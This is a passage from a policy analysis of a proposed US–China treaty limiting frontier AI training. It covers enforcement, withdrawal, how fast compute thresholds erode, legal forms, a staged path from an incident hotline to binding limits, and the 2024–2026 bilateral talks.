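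Sanctions go further and include trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. MIRI cites North Korea, which announced its departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Sanctions can make cheating more expensive, but they usually work too slowly to interrupt a 96-day run. Sanctions between the United States and China would also hurt the country that imposed them.

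#### Sabotage and military force

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows a party to use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy data centres if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target can be another party or an outsider. Force must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in Iran, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

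The legal basis for using force to stop a training run is doubtful. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", or when the Security Council authorises it. Some governments and lawyers extend self-defence to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not obviously an attack. Two countries can't change this by signing a treaty, because the Charter takes precedence over other agreements and states that never joined the treaty keep all their rights.

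Oddly, a member of the Executive Council such as China could veto an inspection of its own data centre but not an American strike on it. A party can attack on its own judgement, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. If that review also requires consensus, an attacker with a seat on the Council could block any finding against itself.

It is uncertain whether either country would carry out such a strike. Both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a data centre could start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to avoid. The threat is therefore least believable against the two countries most able to build a dangerous system. It is more believable against weaker states, which might refuse to join for that reason. A government that expected air strikes would also have reason to bury its data centres or spread them out, which would make inspection harder. Bombs can destroy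 chips, just as they can destroy uranium centrifuges, but they can't destroy every copy of a model that its developers have already sent elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty permits, so it is better to write down the limits and make the deterrent clear. They also accept that an agreement could leave the threat unstated, as similar agreements often do. Leaving it unstated looks better for a narrow treaty between the two powers, because each would keep whatever right of self-defence it already has, and neither would have to ask its legislature or public to approve foreign attacks on its own soil.

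### Leaving the treaty

Arms control treaties usually let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have put its "supreme interests" at risk. The member judges this for itself, so in practice the clause mostly sets how long leaving takes. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

MIRI's draft also requires a year's notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and Article XII continues to apply to it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. MIRI argues that the clause is justified because members would hold most of the world's AI hardware, so a departing member would be more dangerous than a country that never joined.

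A government that believes its supreme interests are at stake has little reason to hand over equipment it thinks it needs. At the mid-2025 price of an H100, China's estimated stock of 2.7 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $84 billion, not counting the businesses that depend on it. A clause requiring a state to hand over such equipment when it withdraws comes close to forbidding withdrawal. It may also deter governments from joining, since few will accept a permanent limit on such an important technology when they can't foresee its effects.

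A lighter clause would keep all limits and inspections in place during the notice period and then let the state leave with its chips. The remaining parties would lose the treaty's protection, but they would have a year to prepare, compared with a breakout time of weeks or months. This works only if the departing state serves out its notice. North Korea expelled inspectors and then, in January 2003, declared that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. A draft should therefore treat the expulsion of inspectors as a serious breach in itself, so that the other parties can respond without waiting for the notice period to end.

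### How fast a compute threshold loses force

A treaty can also fail even if every party complies, because the compute needed for a given ability may fall over time. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a system that needs *C* FLOP when the treaty begins will need *C* ÷ *rᵗ* after *t* years.

If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a dangerous system would need 10²⁷, the limit rules that system out with a tenfold margin. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the margin is gone after log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years, and developers can build the system legally. Enforcement would weaken sooner, because a violator would need only a third of the operations after one year. The 30,000-chip breakout that took 96 days would then take 32. The 41-day response, which was fast enough when the treaty began, would become too slow after about nine months.

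MIRI's draft uses the threefold estimate, which comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold, including a guess of about fourfold by Amodei of Anthropic.

More recent work suggests faster change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pretraining. For each level of ability, it fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The paper's overall estimate for the following year is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% range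 of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Tenfold margin disappears after | Chips needed three years later for a run that took 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (older trend) | 25 months | 1,100 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 12 months | 30 |
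| 20× (MIRI's expectation) | 9 months | 4 |
| 60× (MIRI's weighted average) | 7 months | 1, in about two weeks |

The bottom figure in the last column should not be taken literally, because it assumes that an extreme rate, estimated from very few models, continues for three years. But even at a tenfold rate, a limit that initially restricted a large data centre would end up restricting a few servers.

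A treaty might slow the technical progress that erodes it. Epoch AI thinks a lot of the measured progress comes from better data, including data written by larger models. In an early example, developers trained a small model called DistilBERT on the outputs of a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Training on a larger model's outputs reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it can't by itself produce an ability that no model has yet. If a treaty stopped everyone from training larger models, this source of progress would eventually run short.

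Some improvements also help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the historical trend may therefore reflect the growth in training runs, which a cap would stop. Fixed thresholds would probably become less effective quickly against imitations of today's best models and more slowly against abilities beyond them. Those new abilities matter more for loss of control, so this is fairly good news for a treaty, although the supporting experiments used models that are tiny by current standards.

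#### The evidence from pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote for METR, examines these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

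Multiplying the threefold estimate by seven would be wrong, because loss falls both when a developer finds better methods and when it uses more compute, and only better methods weaken a compute threshold. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using the research and spare compute it had accumulated. If so, the steep part of the curve may not last.

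The flat part of the curve is also misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of test data was small.

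Stronger evidence that erosion could speed up comes from inside Anthropic. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is when AI has made overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace reached without much help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's investigation of the company that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. If research on efficiency also doubled in speed, two years of improvement would fit into one, and a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold.

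### Keeping the limits up to date

A treaty therefore needs a way to update its numerical limits without a new negotiation. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body tests newly trained models to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve. It can then change thresholds and definitions unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. Amendments to the articles need the Council's consensus. All the parties meet to review the agreement every three years, compared with every five for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a threefold yearly fall compounds to a factor of 27 in three years, so most of the adjustment has to happen between conferences.

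The veto is the weak point because a country whose companies are approaching the limit can block a reduction, leaving the old threshold in force as it loses its effect. Drafters could instead have the threshold fall automatically, for example by about 9% a month (roughly threefold a year), unless both powers agree to stop it. Neither power could then weaken the treaty alone by doing nothing. But the limit would cover more and more ordinary work. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, it would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

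Another possibility is to limit something closer to ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing that company's loss curve too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as one in which companies would agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

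Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss doesn't need constant revision as methods become more efficient, because a more efficient method lowers the loss and so brings the developer to the limit sooner. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Under a limit on loss alone, all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 might have counted as almost nothing.

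Comparing models between countries would also be difficult. Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on the data and on how each model divides text into tokens. A developer subject to a limit would also want its model to look worse than it is, and could do this by leaving text similar to the test out of the training data. Inspectors would need to choose the test text themselves, keep it secret and draw it from many subjects. Even then, it would be better to add a loss threshold to the compute threshold than to replace it. A run would need approval if it either used more than a set amount of compute or brought the loss below a set level, so that a developer with a much more efficient method could not stay outside the treaty just by using fewer chips.

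## Choosing the parties, the legal form and the order of steps

The treaty's limits, inspections and penalties apply only to states that have joined, and only while their governments consider themselves bound. Drafters therefore have to choose the parties and the legal form. They also have to decide what to ask for first, because no government is likely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres at the start.

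### Three possible memberships

| | United States and China | States with frontier AI or chip production | All states, through the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, with two governments to satisfy | Slower, with perhaps ten governments and a dispute over Taiwan | Slowest, probably many years |
| Coverage | Most frontier developers, but few of the key chip suppliers | Developers, chip factories and, if invited, the main hosts of rented chips | Everyone who ratifies |
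| Legitimacy | Weak, since two rivals make rules for the rest | Somewhat better | Strongest |
| Outsiders | Suppliers and hosts at once, new developers later | States that attract relocated data centres | Only states that refuse to join |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years, which might be long enough to recruit other states.

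But countries other than the United States and China matter well before they have frontier models. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies control steps in chip production that a chip register has to cover, and developers rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress cites a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best current Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, inspectors with access to every data centre in the United States and China would still have missed that training run.

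A group of about ten states could close most of this gap. The treaty needs to cover Taiwan because of TSMC, but Beijing would not sign a text that treated Taiwan as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member, and a similar side arrangement could let inspectors work in TSMC's factories. Taiwan might object if any of the inspectors were Chinese officials.

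The UN route has the best claim to legitimacy. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few people in a handful of companies now make choices that could endanger everyone, and calls for a representative process to make those choices instead. But the UN route is slow. Negotiators in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and the treaty took almost five more years to enter into force.

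The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined two of these approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, other states obtained changes, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Almost every state has since joined. The United States and China could likewise write the first draft of an AI treaty, and a wider group could then revise it.

#### What other states would receive

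States without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Many of them now complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

An AI treaty would face the same problem. MIRI's draft relies mainly on access to chips and markets. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also share AI's economic gains, for example through income transfers or subsidised goods. They think governments are more likely to accept and keep such commitments if these are made before the gains arrive. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could be built to obey treaties, lists enforcing these promises over time among the main hurdles. Once other states have given up their own projects, the leading states have less reason to keep paying.

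Providing benefits in instalments would help. For instance, each member could receive an annual allowance of computing time and stop cooperating with inspections if it did not arrive. Middle-sized economies also have some leverage of their own, because they can refuse market access to AI agents that don't meet agreed standards.

### Legal forms

In international law, every binding agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title. In American law, only agreements that need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate are treaties, and binding agreements that don't go through that procedure are executive agreements (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress). A president can make some executive agreements alone. Others, called congressional-executive agreements, need the approval of both houses of Congress through ordinary legislation.

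| Form | Approval in Washington | Approval in Beijing | How a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | A US president can probably withdraw alone; China repeats its approval procedure |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | Probably the same as for a treaty | As above, but the American statute stays until Congress repeals it |
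| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | State Council or Standing Committee, depending on content | The next president gives notice |
| Framework convention with protocols | Separate approval for the convention and each protocol | Also separate | A government leaves a protocol or never joins it |
| Political commitment | The president or officials | The leadership | Either government stops complying |

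#### Approval in Washington

A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate if all 100 senators vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that in September 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China that included technical verification. All 17 are Democrats, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports, and they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They are about a quarter of the votes a treaty would need.

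The Senate can also attach reservations that change what the United States has agreed to. The president must accept them or abandon ratification, and the other party must accept them too. China could therefore finish negotiating a treaty and then have to consider different terms.

Even if 67 senators approved the treaty, it might not bind American companies, because many treaty provisions have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A limit on training runs would almost certainly need such a law, with penalties and inspection powers. A congressional-executive agreement would let Congress approve the text and pass those rules in the same statute, so it looks like the most practical form for binding limits. Congress used this form for arms control in 1972, when it passed a joint resolution approving the interim agreement on American and Soviet missile launchers,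 while the treaty on missile defences went to the Senate.

A president acting alone would have a weaker legal case. American law forbids agreements that limit the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way unless they are treaties or Congress authorises them. Whether a frontier model counts as an armament is debatable, but opponents would certainly say it does.

#### Approval in Beijing

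Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates and signs. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify several kinds of agreement, including political treaties and any text that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. Protection for engineers who talk to foreign inspectors would probably conflict with the counter-espionage law, so an AI treaty with serious verification would have to go to the Standing Committee.

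In China, the Communist Party leadership would make the decision that matters before the treaty reached formal approval. Rules published by the State Council in 2022 require officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests to the party's Central Committee before concluding them. If the leadership wants the treaty, formal approval should not be difficult.

#### How long a signature lasts

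The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. The treaty had no end date, but President Trump withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and did not need a Senate vote to do so. The two-thirds requirement makes it hard for the United States to join a treaty, but it doesn't make withdrawal harder. Congress can also pass a law that conflicts with a treaty. American courts try to reconcile the two, but if they can't, they apply the later law and the United States is in breach of the treaty under international law, as ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains.

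Congress could make it harder for a president to withdraw. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could include a similar clause in the statute approving an AI agreement, though no court has ruled on whether such a clause is constitutional. In China, withdrawal must follow the same procedure as approval, but this is a weak check because the same leadership controls both decisions.

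Physical arrangements might last longer than legal ones. MIRI's researchers suggest that each country could install switches in the other's large chip clusters that would permanently disable them. Alternatively, new chips could require regular permission from several governments to keep working. A president who withdrew from the treaty would then lose the use of the chips. Neither country's military is likely to accept the switches soon, since its rival could also use them in a crisis.

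The National Institute for Public Policy objects that binding agreements favour China, because courts and regulators would make American companies comply while Chinese officials ignored the rules. This is a good reason not to rely on domestic courts for enforcement. The objection is weaker against limits that foreign inspectors can check, such as a cap on the size of training runs at registered sites.

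### A framework convention with protocols

Under a proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, states would first sign a convention with three aims that are easy to agree on: to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. The convention would set up a regular conference of the parties but leave most other institutions for later. Specific duties, which are harder to agree on, would go into separate protocols, with nine suggested topics ranging from military AI to fair access.

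Safety would come first. A core group could adopt that protocol before it applied to everyone. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules.
- Those with manageable risk would need a licence under common standards.
- Those with tolerable but higher risk could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build a system with unacceptable risk until safety methods improved.

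A political council would set the boundaries on the advice of a scientific commission, and an agency would monitor compliance. If scientists disagreed about a system's risk, the council would rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the usual standard for nuclear plants, a chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. The 1% a month in the AI Futures Project's example is about 11% a year, more than a thousand times that limit, and the outcome would be much worse.

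The proposal leaves the hardest questions open, including how to verify compliance and why states would accept limits on their own technology. Its safety protocol also covers weapons and other misuse, so a narrow treaty would use only part of it.

Experience with framework conventions is mixed. States signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts, two years later. Few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes were on the way. On climate change, the US Senate approved the framework convention in 1992, but in 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining a protocol that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. AI chips, like ozone-depleting chemicals, have few producers, but the leading companies have no substitute to sell, so the climate case is the more worrying precedent. States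 could easily approve a convention on AI and then stall on the safety protocol.

### The case for waiting

Some people who favour American–Chinese cooperation think governments should not seek any binding text yet. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, want a regular forum where American and Chinese officials and engineers compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side giving anything up. They advise against aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms", and would consider red lines only after smaller steps had restored some trust. Other countries could join the forum later, but it would never regulate.

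Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would take precautions because they served its own security, regardless of what the other did. Talks would help both improve their precautions and learn more about each other's. Without this knowledge, each would assume the other was cutting corners to win. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorses a slightly more ambitious list, from the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan, that includes non-binding safety guidelines. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

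This approach has worked before. During the Cold War, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had better locks, whether or not Moscow promised anything in return. Many AI precautions also benefit those who take them, even if others don't do the same. For example, a company gains by keeping its hacking tests off the internet whatever its rivals do.

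The approach is much weaker for precautions that make a state lose its lead. In the first section's example of a modest danger, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, and exchanging testing methods does not change those payoffs.

In the example of a severe danger, talks could help, because each state wants to hold back if the other will. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. On average, A gets −25(1 − *p*) by holding back and −5*p* − 20(1 − *p*) by racing, so holding back is better only if *p* is above 0.5. Talks might raise *p*, but A's restraint improves B's result whether B holds back (from −25 to 0) or races (from −20 to −5). B therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends, and A learns little from the promise. The Institute for Progress makes the same point about automated research, where each country may have an incentive to claim that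 it is managing the risks without doing so.

Sheehan's partial answer is that officials can't take such claims on trust, but a long technical discussion often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. That is harder to fake than a promise. The discussion could also show A whether B sees the danger as severe, which matters a lot in this model, but it wouldn't show what B is doing. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They can only do so if somebody has prepared the next step, so it makes sense to start the exchange now and work on verification at the same time.

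### From a hotline to binding limits

MIRI's researchers describe six stages, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration and begin research on verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about important AI systems and data centres each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. The governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are being used.
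4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to solve alignment and related problems.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The description doesn't specify what must happen before moving from one stage to the next. The table below lists suggested conditions for a shorter path that ends with binding limits.

| Step | Parties and form | What must be true before the next step |
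|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident hotline | United States and China; political commitment | Each side has a technical office with authority to answer, and both have passed unannounced drills |
| 2. Rules for incidents | United States and China; executive agreement | Reports match the victims' evidence, and meetings have continued through a political dispute |
| 3. Declarations of chips, large training runs and automated research | The same two, with voluntary reports from others; political commitment or executive agreement | Intelligence and trade records don't seriously contradict the declarations |
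| 4. Trial inspections | The same two and a few host states; executive agreement | Inspectors find planted violations without learning important secrets |
| 5. Binding limits | Also the chip-producing states; treaty or congressional-executive agreement | — |

#### The hotline

Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two governments agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the channel as little more than an open line between the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no standing technical staff. Yang also doubts that the Cold War hotline is a good model, because a few states controlled all the nuclear weapons, while AI capability is spread among companies and users everywhere.

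A better hotline would connect people who can read a system's logs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, which deals with the bureaucratic side of the talks, finds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating models. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake. Until each government appoints one office to receive warnings, an urgent one could take hours to reach someone who can interpret it.

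#### An Incidents at Sea Agreement for AI

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. The two navies began talks in October 1971 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and refrain from simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns at the other side's vessels. It did not limit either side's fleet. The navies warned of dangerous exercises in advance, exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. It was an executive agreement with a three-year term that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice.

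Naval officers ran the reviews, which continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The agreement did not end every confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right of passage.

An AI version could turn two rules suggested earlier, on runaway attacks and on hacking tests, into short clauses:

> A Party that learns of an attack by AI agents operating from its territory shall stop the agents, inform the other Party within 24 hours and preserve the records. Each Party shall ensure that nobody tests AI agents for hacking ability on computers connected to the public internet.

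The second rule might need a new law in the United States or commitments from the companies. The first would be easier, and it suits an early agreement because victims have their own evidence. The comparison with the sea does not hold for incidents inside a laboratory, because no second party is there to report a near miss.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998. The dialogue would have a coordinating group and technical subgroups, include industry representatives, and review incidents afterwards as well as report them. The 1998 agreement set up meetings but established few rules for ships and aircraft. It did not prevent the collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of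 Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Because of that history, the AI meetings should have to survive a political dispute before the parties rely on them for anything larger.

#### Declarations and trials

As the third step, the Institute for Progress recommends that the two countries develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. These could build on the voluntary safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The guidelines would follow an "if-then" pattern. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated research were dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, it would move people and chips to safety research or to serving customers. As with the nine-month rule, people who expect slow progress would have little reason to object.

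The two countries would also discuss which verification tools they would accept, and whether each other's inspectors or a third party should use them. Meanwhile the United States would build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre at home. The same recommendations call for much tighter controls on chip exports to China, partly to gain leverage. The Chinese government may find it hard to see the talks and the export controls as parts of the same policy.

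The trial inspections need a pass mark. Each government could hide forbidden training runs at a test site and see whether the other's inspectors found them. If the inspectors found all 29 of the runs hidden there, this would give 95% confidence in a detection rate of at least 90%, because a team with a lower rate would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. A treaty with heavy penalties could accept a lower detection rate. Finding three out of three would be enough to show a rate of at least 25% with the same confidence. These figures apply only to the kinds of cheating included in the trial, and a government might save its best methods until after the trial.

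If the four preparatory steps took six months each and ran one after another, binding limits would start after two years. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of 100, at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall each year. Work on the steps therefore has to overlap. Engineers can build the verification equipment and try to defeat it while diplomats negotiate the hotline, and lawyers can draft the limits with the numbers left blank. Each promise should take effect only when its conditions in the table are met, but work on it can begin earlier. A serious incident might make both governments willing to skip a step, and they would then need a text ready to sign.

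## The talks between the United States and China, and what blocks a binding text

American and Chinese officials have begun work on the first of these steps, the incident hotline. Since 2024 their governments have also agreed to keep talking about AI and to leave decisions on nuclear weapons to people. Nothing they have agreed to so far limits what a developer may build.

### From Geneva to Washington

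The two governments often describe the same meeting differently, so a drafter needs to know which points both have confirmed.

| Meeting | Both governments confirm | Only one side has said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials held a first dialogue on AI | Nothing of substance |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI, and officials would start talking | China: a formal agreement to open a dialogue. United States: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
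| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, another round in November | United States: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | United States: a deal that people must take part in military decisions |

The Geneva talks had no follow-up for two years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a second round never reached the agenda after the Trump administration took office in 2025. Asia Society blames the staffing of the talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. None of these bodies could test frontier models or had authority over the companies that make them, so there was little to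 keep the talks going when the U.S. administration changed.

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The US government issued no matching statement, although Trump mentioned "guardrails" to reporters and Bessent told CNBC that the two AI superpowers would start talking.

In September it was still unclear whether they would. On the 7th, a Chinese spokesperson would confirm only that the two sides were in contact, Shao and Feng (2026) report in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*. On the 20th, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a trade meeting that also covered AI, while The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus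 on trade, AI* (2026) gives the two subjects equal prominence. The two sides were already discussing the incident channel there, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

On the morning of the summit, Trump lowered expectations by posting that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", as quoted in The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Two days later, however, both governments announced the dialogue, the channel and the November round. All three appear in the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and in the White House fact sheet described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Berkowitz points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

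The two governments' different names for AI could cause confusion in a treaty. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, while Chinese official texts still say "artificial intelligence". MIRI's draft bans superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An American official used to the new vocabulary could read that as a ban on all AI. A treaty would be clearer if it avoided the word and defined the systems it covers by their compute or abilities.

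Before the September talks, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed five results that the American think tank thought worth pursuing:

- an emergency line for AI safety
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a working group on slowing frontier development
- a declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control
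- a joint statement by the presidents about loss of control

The summit produced the first, plus a date for more talks.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a television interview on 20 November, the day after the leaders met, Bessent described the Shenzhen deal in three different ways, according to AsiaOne. In the first version, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the third, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile on its own would violate the first version and probably satisfy the third. If the two governments had agreed on a text, Bessent would presumably have used its wording.

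The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Guangming Online, ed. Xiong, 2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese record describes no specific safety mechanism.

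China has neither confirmed nor denied the deal. It may have agreed in private, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into something more definite. Either way, nobody can yet cite the deal as a Chinese commitment. Xi's published sentence is more useful for a narrow treaty than Bessent's because it covers civilian as well as military systems and concerns control itself, though it states an aim without creating a duty.

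#### The November round

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a plan to share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

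As of 6 December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in Caixin that it was still due that month. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round, or it may have been delayed.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Advance reports are about trade, and AsiaOne expects the meeting to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of the tariff truce. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had already hollowed out the G20's own agenda. The leaders could still name the offices at each end of the incident line, which would need no new law and little preparation.

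### What each government wants from the talks

Bessent's stated aims mostly concern misuse. The first, in May, was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported before the September talks on an American proposal for AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this framing steers the talks away from anything that would constrain the two states. By November, Bessent had added the aim of exchanging methods for testing models before release, which is closer to the subject of a narrow treaty.

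China's aims for the November talks are surprisingly close to those of a narrow treaty on loss of control. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account that spoke to people involved in the negotiations, sets out three aims. The two sides should first settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They should then agree which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. The third aim is to give more countries a voice in the discussion.

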